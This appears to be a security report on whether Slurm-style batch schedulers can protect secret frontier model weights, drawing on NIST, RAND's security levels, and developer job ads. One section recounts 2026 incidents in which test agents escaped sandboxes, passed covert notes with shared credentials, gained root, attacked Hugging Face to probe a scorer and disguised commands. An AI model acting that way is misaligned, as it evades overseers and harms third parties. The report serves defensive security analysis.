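# Can Batch Schedulers Built for Cooperative Users Protect Frontier Model Weights?

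## What is a batch scheduler, and whom does it trust?

A batch scheduler is software that queues users' jobs and assigns them to the machines of a cluster, a set of computers on a fast shared network that can work on one problem together. A user submits a script, and the scheduler runs it when enough machines are free. The most widely used is Slurm, a free program for Linux that the company SchedMD has developed since 2010. According to SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Slurm first came out in 2002 and now runs on a majority of the TOP500, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

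Training a large AI model is also a batch job, though an enormous one. It produces the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. For a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models, the weights are among the most valuable things on the cluster. Slurm began at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and spread through research computing centres, many of them academic. The people with accounts there are colleagues, or at least colleagues of colleagues, and many of Slurm's defaults make sense only in that setting. A company with secret weights has to worry that people who already have accounts might copy them.

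### One training job, from login to checkpoint

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli et al., 2024) divides a high-performance computing (HPC) system into four zones.

| Zone | What sits there | Who gets at it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Users and administrators, from outside networks |
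| Management | The scheduler's controller, identity services, configuration, logs | Administrators; users only through the scheduler's commands |
| High-performance computing | Compute nodes (the machines on which jobs run) and the fast network between them | Users' jobs |
| Data storage | The parallel file system, archives | Any node that mounts the storage |

Suppose a researcher wants to train a language model on 64 compute nodes for two weeks. She begins in the access zone, on a login node, an ordinary Linux machine shared with everyone else working on the cluster that day. *HPC Cybersecurity Best Practices*, Adamson's talk for users of the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes much the same path, starting with a two-factor login. On the login node, she copies in her data and writes a script that names her program, the number of machines and the time she needs. Then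 she submits the script.

The request goes to Slurm's controller, slurmctld, in the management zone. The controller keeps the queue, ranks the waiting jobs by priority and picks the nodes. It works with partitions, which SchedMD likens to job queues, each with its own limits on job size, running time and permitted users. These rules determine who may use which nodes and for how long, but they don't govern which files a job reads once it is running.

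When 64 nodes come free, her script starts, and the controller signs a credential allowing this piece of work to run on those nodes. The launch command in her script passes the credential to the nodes. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* gives speed as the reason for this arrangement, which takes most of the work of launching off the controller.

Every compute node runs a background program called slurmd. SchedMD compares it to a remote shell, because it waits for work, executes it, returns the status and waits for more. It has to run as root, the Linux administrator account with full control of the machine, because it starts and manages processes for many different people. For this job it starts processes under the researcher's numeric user ID, say 5012. The operating system on each node then treats the processes as hers and identifies their owner only by that number. So 5012 must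 mean the same person on every machine, and SchedMD requires one uniform set of user and group IDs across the cluster. SchedMD recommends running the controller under an ordinary service account. Slurm's most privileged component therefore runs on the same machines as the users' code, which is slightly odd if one considers a possible attacker.

Once the training program is running, its parts exchange intermediate results over the fast network. Much of this traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one node reads or writes another's memory without passing through the operating system. Guo and colleagues point out that RDMA therefore bypasses the protections the operating system's kernel would have applied.

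The program periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, often with the state of the optimizer (the part of the training program that adjusts the weights), so that a crash loses hours of work rather than the whole fortnight's. The checkpoint goes to the parallel file system, storage that all nodes mount at once and that can move up to terabytes per second. The file carries its owner's number and a few permission settings that control who else may read it. According to Guo and colleagues, most such file systems rely on the operating systems of the nodes that mount them to enforce those settings. They warn that a rogue machine able to mount the file system has complete control over all the data on it.

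When the job ends, Slurm can record who ran it in an accounting database. The checkpoints stay where they are, and the researcher can fetch them later through a login node or a data transfer node. If this had been a frontier model, the job would have been a weight-bearing run, meaning one that holds a frontier model's weights in memory or on disk. By the time she downloaded the weights, they would have been in three of the four zones. The fourth zone holds the software that directs the other three.

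### Four assumptions in one

The cooperative-user trust model is the assumption that people with accounts on a shared cluster may make mistakes but will not attack one another or the system. It is visible mostly in default settings. It combines at least four narrower assumptions, which are worth separating because different parts of the cluster depend on different ones and an attacker needs only one to be false.

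**Users do not attack each other.** Login nodes, shared compute nodes and the scheduler's displays all depend on this assumption. In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), Prout, Reuther and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which runs a supercomputing centre for defence research, report that users on a shared system can by default see one another's processes, that most schedulers show everybody's queued and running jobs, and that schedulers by default put several users' jobs on the same compute node. Standard libraries for passing messages between the parts of a parallel job do not encrypt the data or check who is at the other end. Slurm does not by itself limit access to compute nodes, so a centre has to install an extra module to keep users from logging in to nodes running someone else's work. SANS's *Network Segmentation of Users on Multi-User Servers and Networks* observes that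 security controls rarely cover the network traffic between users, even though hundreds of them may be running jobs at once. Often only file permissions and the operating system's own enforcement separate one tenant (a user or group sharing the cluster with others) from the next.

**Nodes report identities truthfully.** If they don't, the controller and the storage are at risk. Each request reaches the controller with a numeric user ID. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, Slurm validates that ID by requiring the sending machine to hold a secret key shared across the cluster, usually through a service called MUNGE. This establishes that the request came from a member machine, but only that machine can verify which user sent it. The parallel file system similarly relies on the node that mounts it to do the checking. A node under hostile control is therefore much more dangerous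 than a hostile user. Guo and colleagues say that root on one compute node may, depending on configuration, be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster.

**Administrators are assumed to be honest.** Anyone with root on the management servers can change the configuration of every node, and the logs are usually kept in the same zone. Guo and colleagues find that storage cannot be effectively separated, in terms of administrative privilege, from the machines it serves, so it offers little independent protection. Encrypting the file system as a whole does not protect one user's data from another user. Encryption under user or group keys would shut out even the system administrator, and the NIST guide recommends it where possible, but it is not part of the ordinary arrangement. Centres do guard the management zone, for instance with a separate gateway machine or a private network connection,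 and they often let only a smaller group access the configuration system. These measures limit who has administrative access more than they limit what those people can do with it.

**The perimeter keeps strangers out.** Everything behind the login node depends on this assumption. *Defining a Comprehensive Threat Model for High Performance Computational Clusters* (Mogilevsky, Lee and Yurcik, 2018) describes security measures concentrated at the edge of the cluster, with few obstacles inside. Its figures come from the June 2005 TOP500 list. It says many clusters have "a very soft, unprotected inside". Centres left messages on the internal network unencrypted for efficiency, which is tolerable as long as everyone on that network belongs there.

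The four are not independent. A thief with a stolen password gets past the perimeter as a user, and the cluster's safety then depends on someone who is not cooperative. If the thief goes on to gain root on a node, which requires no further failure at the perimeter, the node's reports about identity become worthless too.

### Why academic centres accepted this

Supercomputing centres trust their users mainly out of necessity, not carelessness. An office can give its staff a short list of approved applications and forbid the rest. A supercomputing centre can't, because the service it provides is running code that nobody else has reviewed. Prout and colleagues write that every HPC user is a software developer, though software development is seldom the user's field. Much of what runs is a first version, with bugs and no security built in. Since the centre can't vet the programs, it vets the people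 and gives accounts to those it decides to trust.

A research cluster brings together users from several organisations with different rules and goals, whereas staff in an ordinary company answer to one employer with one set of rules. At a university, a new class of users also arrives every autumn. These users are there to collaborate, which means sharing data and code. Linux usually lets the owner of a file decide who else may read it, which is convenient for a research group that needs to share a dataset quickly. Running several users' jobs on the same node also gets more work out of expensive hardware, because it uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

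The machines are also built for speed, and Guo and colleagues remark that their users may value security only so far as it does not significantly slow the system. Prout and colleagues put the slowdown from the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, at 15 to 40%. Even a delay of a few milliseconds, unnoticeable on a web page, can significantly degrade a parallel job whose nodes wait on each other. Some centres relaxed security in response. Mogilevsky and colleagues mention clusters that exposed all their compute nodes to public networks so that users could log in to them directly, and clusters that switched off authentication between nodes to make jobs start sooner. Layered defence also fell out of favour in places, because a second check on the same activity added further delay.

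The argument from speed deserves some suspicion, though. Prout and colleagues, who have run such systems for more than two decades, say that many security measures don't affect performance. Hiding one user's processes from another, for example, is a configuration setting. Where such openness persisted, habit and convenience probably mattered as much as speed.

The bargain was reasonable because what a hostile user could take had only modest value. Much academic work ends in a published paper. An intruder might steal computing time, spoil a simulation or see someone's results early, and a centre could rationally accept some of that risk to keep its machine usable. This was never true of every academic cluster, since some hold patient records or export-controlled data.

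### The model in practice

University clusters do control access. At Oak Ridge, Adamson explains, a review body approves the scope of each project, users may not share their login tokens, and every activity should trace back to an identifiable person who intended it. File permissions prevent casual reading of other users' files, and accounting records make it possible to identify whose job filled the disk. These controls work tolerably well against mistakes and against users who take more than their fair share.

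Adamson describes Oak Ridge's security model as one of sheriffs and deputies, in which users do part of the work. The sheriffs are the facility's own controls, such as authorization, firewall rules and scheduler policy. The deputies are the users, who are responsible for writing correct code, checking its inputs and managing access to their project. Prout (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, the slides of a talk on the Lincoln Laboratory system, rejects that division for anything essential: "If everyone is responsible for something, no one is". Prout seems right about deliberate threats. Users who turn malicious, or whose accounts are being used by someone else, cannot be relied on to protect the system, while the facility's controls at least do not depend on the goodwill of the person they restrain.

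Practice has been moving in Prout's direction. Lincoln Laboratory now uses enforced settings to separate users across its whole system. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* advises administrators to hide users' jobs from one another and to isolate temporary files on shared nodes. In May 2026, Guo, Licata and colleagues published NIST's security overlay for HPC. It adapts 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue and lists protecting AI models as one reason to secure these systems. However, the overlay starts from NIST's moderate baseline and leaves organisations that need stronger security to build on it.

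Current practice is mixed, as a cluster that opened this year shows. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker et al., 2026) describes a small Slurm system at two Austrian sites that admits researchers from many institutions with the logins they already hold. Its builders refused to let users run jobs through Docker, a common tool for packaging software, because access to Docker's background service amounts to root access on the node. The public web service cannot carry out privileged changes. These wait in a queue for approval, and a separate program then applies them. Yet a job submitted from the command line runs directly on the machine, outside any container, unless the user asks for one. The builders consider this acceptable "on a semi-trusted research cluster".

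The same cluster keeps the weights of the language models it serves on shared storage. In the builders' tests, loading 140 gigabytes took about 5 seconds from the shared pool and about 20 from a compute node's own disks. Shared storage is the right choice for their purposes. The models they keep loaded are open-weight, so anybody can download them, and a user who copied the files would gain almost nothing.

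### What changes when the weights are secret

The same choice looks very different when that storage holds a frontier developer's unreleased model. Two kinds of adversary who hardly figure in the academic bargain matter here. The first is an insider, a person who misuses legitimate access. Guo and colleagues also count accidental harm by insiders as a threat, and the cooperative-user model was made for that kind of harm. The second is a compromised account, a legitimate account controlled by someone other than its owner. Adamson tells Oak Ridge's users that the facility makes its decisions according to who a person really is, whatever accounts or credentials that person holds. This is a sensible rule for staff who grant and revoke access, but a compute node cannot follow it, because the node receives only a user number, such as 5012, whether the researcher or a thief is using the account.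 Since 2026, developers have also had to count misbehaving AI agents as adversaries, and an agent working under a valid account looks the same to the node.

Weight theft is also harder to notice than most of the offences that academic centres prepare for. Stolen computing time slows the queue, and a sabotaged simulation may give results that somebody questions, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original intact and does not disturb the training run. The thief needs only one successful read of the files, which the cluster is designed to make quickly readable from every node. Once the copy is outside the cluster, revoking the account used to take it does not recover it.

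A developer has broadly three options. It can keep Slurm and harden it until it no longer depends on users' good behaviour. It can leave the scheduler much as it is and confine the weights to a weight enclave, a small, separately guarded set of machines that ordinary accounts cannot reach. Or it can replace the scheduler with one built on different assumptions. Which option would keep frontier weights from a hostile account, and how much it would hinder the cluster's research, depends first on how capable an attacker the developer means to stop.

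## Whom must a frontier developer keep away from its weights?

Most discussion of this question starts from the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five classes by what they can do and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one class and everyone below it.

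### How RAND built the scale

The attacker classes are ranked by operational capacity (OC), from amateurs (OC1) to the few operations that the world's most capable states prioritize (OC5). By definition, each class can do whatever the classes below it can.

RAND next grouped 38 attack vectors into nine categories. An attack vector is a way of reaching a model's weights or getting them out. RAND included a vector if the team found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The list includes hacking, bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and military takeover.

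The experts then scored each vector for each class of attacker, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5. They judged whether a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the corresponding attack. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for the state-grade classes, so a developer worried only about criminals need not defend against those eight.

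Several of the other vectors fit a shared research cluster well. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, the expansion of access from an initial foothold, and possession of a secret on which a whole authentication protocol depends, such as Slurm's shared key. RAND says attacks from different categories are often independent paths to the weights, so heavy spending against one does not make up for neglecting another, and a developer that fully secures its main store can still lose the model through a forgotten checkpoint.

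| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | No number given |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
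| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed completely.

RAND offers the benchmarks for calibration, not as a standard for auditors to certify. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, and very widely at the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. The upper rows of the table are therefore informed guesses, though the lower ones rest on fairly ordinary security practice.

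### The level at which colleagues become suspects

For a cluster full of researchers, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Even SL2 is awkward to meet on the kind of cluster where the researcher with user ID 5012 ran her job. RAND wants developers to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a separate management system. It also rules out copying the weights to an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system. Her checkpoint is close to that, since it is an ordinary file on shared storage with a few permission settings. SL2 still allows the whole relevant development team to have access. It also allows researchers to have copies on other servers, as long as the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them.

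Starting at SL3, RAND bars even authorized users from directly reading any copy of the weights, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. They must instead use an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three designs for it.

Users can work with a model through a set of functions that the security team has reviewed. These let them send text and get text back, or run the forward and backward passes needed for fine-tuning, without seeing the weights. The review is difficult because a function that looks harmless can still leak the whole model. If a function returns one weight at a time, for example, someone can call it until they have all of them.

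Another design lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but lets data leave the server only very slowly. An isolated network gives engineers the most freedom inside it. They can do anything there, including extracting the weights, because the computers have no outside connection and no electronic device may enter or leave the room.

RAND would let at most 100 people use the trickle server, 50 use the isolated network, and 20 copy the weights. Several people must approve every full copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The weights stay in a few centrally managed places, on machines that don't also run less secure workloads. This last condition rules out compute nodes that run several users' jobs at once.

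RAND's example figures for the trickle aren't quite consistent. RAND suggests keeping total output in a year below, say, 1% of the size of the weights, but also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts holding one. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, a single researcher using the full quota would take out 12 gigabytes a year, or 1.2% of their size, and 50 would take out 600 gigabytes, or 60%.

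The thief may not need the whole file, either. Weights rounded to 4 bits each still work decently, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself, so RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file. On that assumption, one account would need more than eight years to remove the necessary 100 gigabytes, while fifty accounts pooling their quotas would need two months. Individual quotas therefore defend well against one dishonest researcher, but they are weak against many accounts working together unless the developer also enforces the overall cap.

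SL4 extends the limit to every connection out of a protected setup, which may be a single machine or an entire data centre. RAND wants hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to enforce a limit of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. Requests from outside pass through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. No one person or pair of people can physically reach the machines without further approval. Changes to the code of the weight interface wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. RAND doubts that the popular machine-learning platforms would pass the software review it envisions, because they depend on so much outside code.

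RAND's experts disagreed about most of this. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued heatedly about whether limiting output does much good. RAND replies that better interfaces ease the conflict, since a researcher who can query a model safely has less need to open the weight file. That is persuasive for much everyday work but less so for training, where the job itself has to hold the weights and keep changing them. RAND also concedes that popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals need full access and fit none of its three designs.

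### Where developers stand

Companies do not publish their security level. The best-informed public estimate comes from Thiergart's talk *Security* (May 2025). Thiergart thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting properly into SL3, a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart has reason to know, as co-lead of a group of around 40 people from across the industry that wants American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. But this was a personal estimate, given without evidence for any particular company, and a lot has happened in the eighteen months since. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids.

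If that estimate was right, most developers were then at about the level where RAND starts to count their own staff as attackers. As worded in May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covered threats from ordinary employees but excluded those who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. It would not have covered a researcher with an account on the training cluster. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception, so a developer can meet a standard with a similar name while promising less protection against insiders.

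The rest of this report uses three attackers as test cases: an insider with legitimate access, an outsider with a stolen researcher account, and an AI agent running under a valid account. All three start past the login node, with permissions that the cluster accepts.

### The insider

Suppose the researcher with user ID 5012 decides to sell the model she has been training. She already has access, knows where the checkpoints are, and probably knows which kinds of activity attract attention. She can wait for a week when a large transfer would look normal. Someone may also have pushed her into it. RAND describes adversaries who talk an employee into a small breach, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose it unless the employee keeps cooperating.

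The insider's disadvantage is that she can be caught. She has a name and a career, and much of RAND's SL3 programme for insiders relies on this. The programme includes background checks, extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, and open warnings that the company monitors access and will prosecute. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but in most of the cases nobody had noticed, and the figure covers only employees who were caught.

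In the most prominent recent case, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of planting it. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

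Reuters followed up in November with *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). Five people told the agency that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One complaint concerned the shared repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it.

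OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said the shared repository does not contain model weights. According to one of Reuters' sources, the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

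Neither the arrest nor the staff warnings show that anyone stole weights. A hidden microphone could not have picked them up, because weights are a very large file that has to travel over a network or leave on a physical device. It could pick up the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, which can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A newer RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the framework to this knowledge. The case has a more limited bearing on weight security. If the charge is true, an engineer who had passed OpenAI's hiring process was willing to work against the company from inside. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers took the case as grounds for tighter controls on what employees can access, which RAND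 also emphasizes.

### The outsider with a researcher's account

Now suppose that 5012 is honest and a thief is using her account, with all its permissions.

Attackers can take over accounts through ordinary security lapses. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with an outdated media program on an employee's own computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. SL2 already requires users to authenticate with a physical security key at login, and again for each sensitive action or after a short pause. These keys block much password theft, but they do less against someone who controls the computer where the owner has just logged in.

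A thief using a stolen account knows less than an insider, so he has to explore to find the checkpoints, and exploring leaves traces. He also has to get the data out over the network, since he cannot carry a disk from the building, and the account's owner may notice something odd. But he may be beyond the reach of any court, and screening staff or watching for unhappy colleagues won't find him, because the account's owner has given no cause for concern.

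RAND nevertheless places criminal groups and disgruntled employees in the same class, on the grounds that stopping either costs about the same. It notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders. This is true of technical measures, because if user 5012 cannot read the weights, neither can someone who has her password. It is much less true of screening and deterrence, so a developer that relies mainly on those has protected itself only against insiders.

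### The agent with a valid account

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It needs credentials to do research, and its developer provides them. Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers should treat agents as a new type of insider threat, and a year later the threat was no longer speculative.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with many of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Some of the exercises may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents.

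The agents did have access to an internal service for downloading software, and OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for it. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that, as early as May, agents in training runs had used those credentials to leave one another notes, without exploiting any flaw. This matters for a shared cluster because the agents held their accounts legitimately and could still use a permission to install software to communicate. Agents later did break in, using flaws they found in the service to gain administrator rights over it and a way on to the internet.

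In July some of these agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), whose investigators had access to more than a thousand transcripts, reports that about 1,200 agents found the improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They had administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters within 13 hours of first running code on one of its machines.

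METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program for the agents' exercises worked. The agents had figured out within hours how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July, some gained root on the machine beneath their sandbox and moved through connected systems. In a separate test the same day, agents on another internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. By the end, agents had full administrator access to a research cluster. The cluster ran on Kubernetes, a system for managing packaged software across many machines, so the incident is not evidence about Slurm's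 code. But root on one machine gave the agents a way into others, which is the danger NIST's guide describes for high-performance computing.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the activity earlier. An internal team saw some of the message-board activity in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. An alert on 19 July finally exposed the activity. OpenAI then shut down the family of internal research models that had driven most of the attack and locked away their weights. As part of wider changes to its research clusters, it also moved the models' checkpoints from their original research locations into restricted storage.

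According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, Anthropic looked for escapes similar to OpenAI's and found that several Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into three organizations, in cases going back to April.

Tests like these are a limited basis for generalizing, because the models were working on hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later ran the exercises with the instructions and controls that surround its public products, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that its newer monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some agents recognized what was going on and refused to take part. But problems have also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI's *Safety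 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not caught.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards that August because of both the July incident and the capabilities of its next model, Astra. It warned that models of Astra's class may have critical cyber capabilities, and it requires monitoring of their written reasoning whenever they use tools, including outside training and tests.

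Capable models can also help the outsider with a stolen account. RAND drew its class boundaries on the assumption that skill is scarce, and warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. A thief who can direct a capable model with its safeguards removed no longer needs much hacking skill. OpenAI expects that other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the models involved in its July incident.

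### What remains of the trust in account holders

Academic centres vet people because they cannot vet programs. Vetting fails when an insider changes sides or a thief uses the account of someone who passed. Both problems are old, and a centre may assume they are rare. The July agents fit neither case, because no employee had changed sides and nobody had stolen a researcher's account. At Oak Ridge, every activity should trace back to an identifiable person who intended it. The agents' activity did trace back to OpenAI staff, who had started the tests but had not intended what the agents did.

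Developers can't rely on deterrence, because an agent has no career to lose. Some of the July agents tried to cover their tracks. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had disguised a command as a different one, though always on a small scale. Logs that an agent's own machine produces are therefore weaker evidence than logs kept somewhere the agent cannot reach.

RAND's headcount limits of 100, 50 and 20 also don't account for agents, because a researcher who launches a thousand of them still counts as one person. If each agent has its own output quota, the calculation for pooled accounts applies. The July agents were willing to pool, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the result would help the others. To restrain agents, a limit has to apply to the total output of the protected machines, whichever account sends it.

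## Do frontier developers train on batch schedulers?

The research cluster that OpenAI's agents took over in July 2026 ran on Kubernetes. Slurm was built for cooperative users, which would be a problem mainly for universities if no frontier developer still used it. Some developers have stopped using it, at least for their largest training runs, but others still rely on it for research and possibly for more.

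Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST published in July, that Slurm is widely used in "HPC-style AI clusters" and that operators of virtualized environments increasingly adopt Kubernetes to manage containers, or packaged programs. They give no figures and do not name the developers in either group. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes in *System architecture* that some AI companies use Slurm and others use Kubernetes. He calls it a myth that AI companies use Kubernetes while scientists use Slurm.

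Companies rarely publish which scheduler they use to train their models, so most of the recent evidence comes from job advertisements. These are good evidence about systems the new employee will operate, but weak evidence about systems listed only as desirable experience, and they reveal little about what other teams run.

| Developer | Largest training runs | Where Slurm appears | Latest evidence |
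|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kubernetes | No sign of it | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Kubernetes with custom scheduling | Useful experience for applicants | June 2026 |
| Meta | MAST, an in-house scheduler, for Llama 3 | Research clusters, including the one that trained Llama 1 and 2 | October 2024 |
| xAI | Kubernetes for Grok-1; undisclosed since | Useful experience for a team working on recommendations | August 2026 |
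| Mistral | Undisclosed | Required experience for cluster engineers | May 2026 |

None of this evidence concerns Chinese laboratories or Google, which has its own cluster manager, Borg, so it can't support a claim about the whole industry.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI fairly clearly trains its most advanced models on Kubernetes. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*, a job advertisement online in July 2026, describes a team that builds and runs the supercomputers for this training. The new engineer would set up and scale large Kubernetes clusters and write software that lets a training job use several of them as if they were one. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Fleet Infrastructure* describes a separate team that manages the GPUs (the processors that do most of the computation in training) for the company's general training and deployment. That team also uses Kubernetes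 and builds its own scheduling and quota systems.

OpenAI still seems to use this arrangement. Its job listing *Software Engineer, Compute Infrastructure*, online in November 2026, names Kubernetes and scheduling as parts of the platform behind both research and products. The security of OpenAI's weights therefore depends partly on the security of Kubernetes. According to another listing, *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, one team is responsible for both the company's Kubernetes clusters and the ways people and programs access the weights.

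Anthropic's job advertisement *Senior Staff+ Software Engineer, Kubernetes Platform*, reposted in June 2026, describes Kubernetes fleets of hundreds of thousands of nodes, spread over several cloud providers and data centres, for training, research and serving models to customers. An earlier advertisement, Anthropic's *Software Engineer*, shows that by November 2025 these clusters included GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The newer advertisement mentions Slurm only as an example of a scheduler that a good applicant might have worked on.

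According to the same advertisement, Anthropic's engineers write extensions to the Kubernetes scheduler for gang scheduling (starting all the parts of a job together or none of them), placing jobs according to the network's layout, and interrupting one job to make room for another. Slurm does all three at Meta. A Kubernetes scheduler with these extensions queues jobs and assigns them to machines, so it is effectively a batch scheduler. OpenAI and Anthropic have left Slurm or never used it, but they still need software that does the same job for many researchers.

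### Meta's research clusters and Llama 3

Meta has published the most detail, though two of its papers seem to conflict. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two Meta clusters that run on Slurm, RSC-1 with 16,000 GPUs and RSC-2 with 8,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names a different scheduler, MAST.

The research clusters resemble those of a very large academic centre. They ran 4 million jobs over 11 months, and users submitted about 7,200 a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 a day to the smaller. Each project has a GPU quota, and researchers submit their work as shell scripts. Jobs on 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of all jobs but used 12% of the GPU resources. One storage service holds home directories and many of the checkpoints, and a second holds checkpoints that the first can't handle.

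Jobs on these clusters can run for at most seven days, and after two hours they can lose their machines to other jobs. Training a large language model for several weeks therefore requires a series of jobs, each resuming from the last checkpoint. The checkpoints must stay in storage after the job that wrote them ends, and the account that submits the next job must be able to read them. Slurm's time limits, which exist for fairness and efficiency, give a thief more opportunities to steal the weights because they are in storage between jobs as well as in memory during them.

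*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained Llama 1 and 2 on its AI Research SuperCluster. The initials match those of the Slurm-scheduled RSC clusters that Kokolis and colleagues describe, and they mention earlier Llama models among those the clusters supported. Slurm therefore almost certainly scheduled the training of both generations, which were Meta's flagship language models at the time.

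Meta moved to its production clusters for Llama 3, which it says are built for the reliability that larger runs need. Meta's own scheduler, MAST, ran the training jobs on up to 16,000 newer GPUs for the largest model. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) reports that MAST can coordinate tens of thousands of GPUs across several data centres, although the GPUs that trained Llama 3 were all in one.

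Lockwood lists Meta as a company that uses Slurm on its big training clusters and cites the paper by Kokolis and colleagues. That is true of the research clusters their paper describes, but not of the separate machines Meta used to train Llama 3, which the Llama 3 paper describes. The Llama 3 paper is from July 2024, so it can't show which scheduler Meta has used to train its models since.

The paper about the Slurm clusters came out three months later, in October 2024, so Meta kept using Slurm after moving its flagship model off it. This matters for weight security because researchers may copy the flagship to a shared Slurm cluster to fine-tune it, test it or study its internals. The weights would then be on a system that assumes cooperative users, whichever scheduler ran the training. Meta has not published how often this happens.

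### xAI and Mistral

xAI, which develops the Grok models, began on Kubernetes. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company described training Grok-1 with its own software built on Kubernetes. By March 2026 it wanted to go further. xAI's *Software Engineer, Compute Infra* is an advertisement for engineers to develop an in-house platform for training and serving models, with better isolation and scale than ready-made systems offer. The company has not disclosed whether this platform already runs its largest jobs. It still required hands-on expertise with Kubernetes from platform engineers in August, in an advertisement headed *Software Engineer*.

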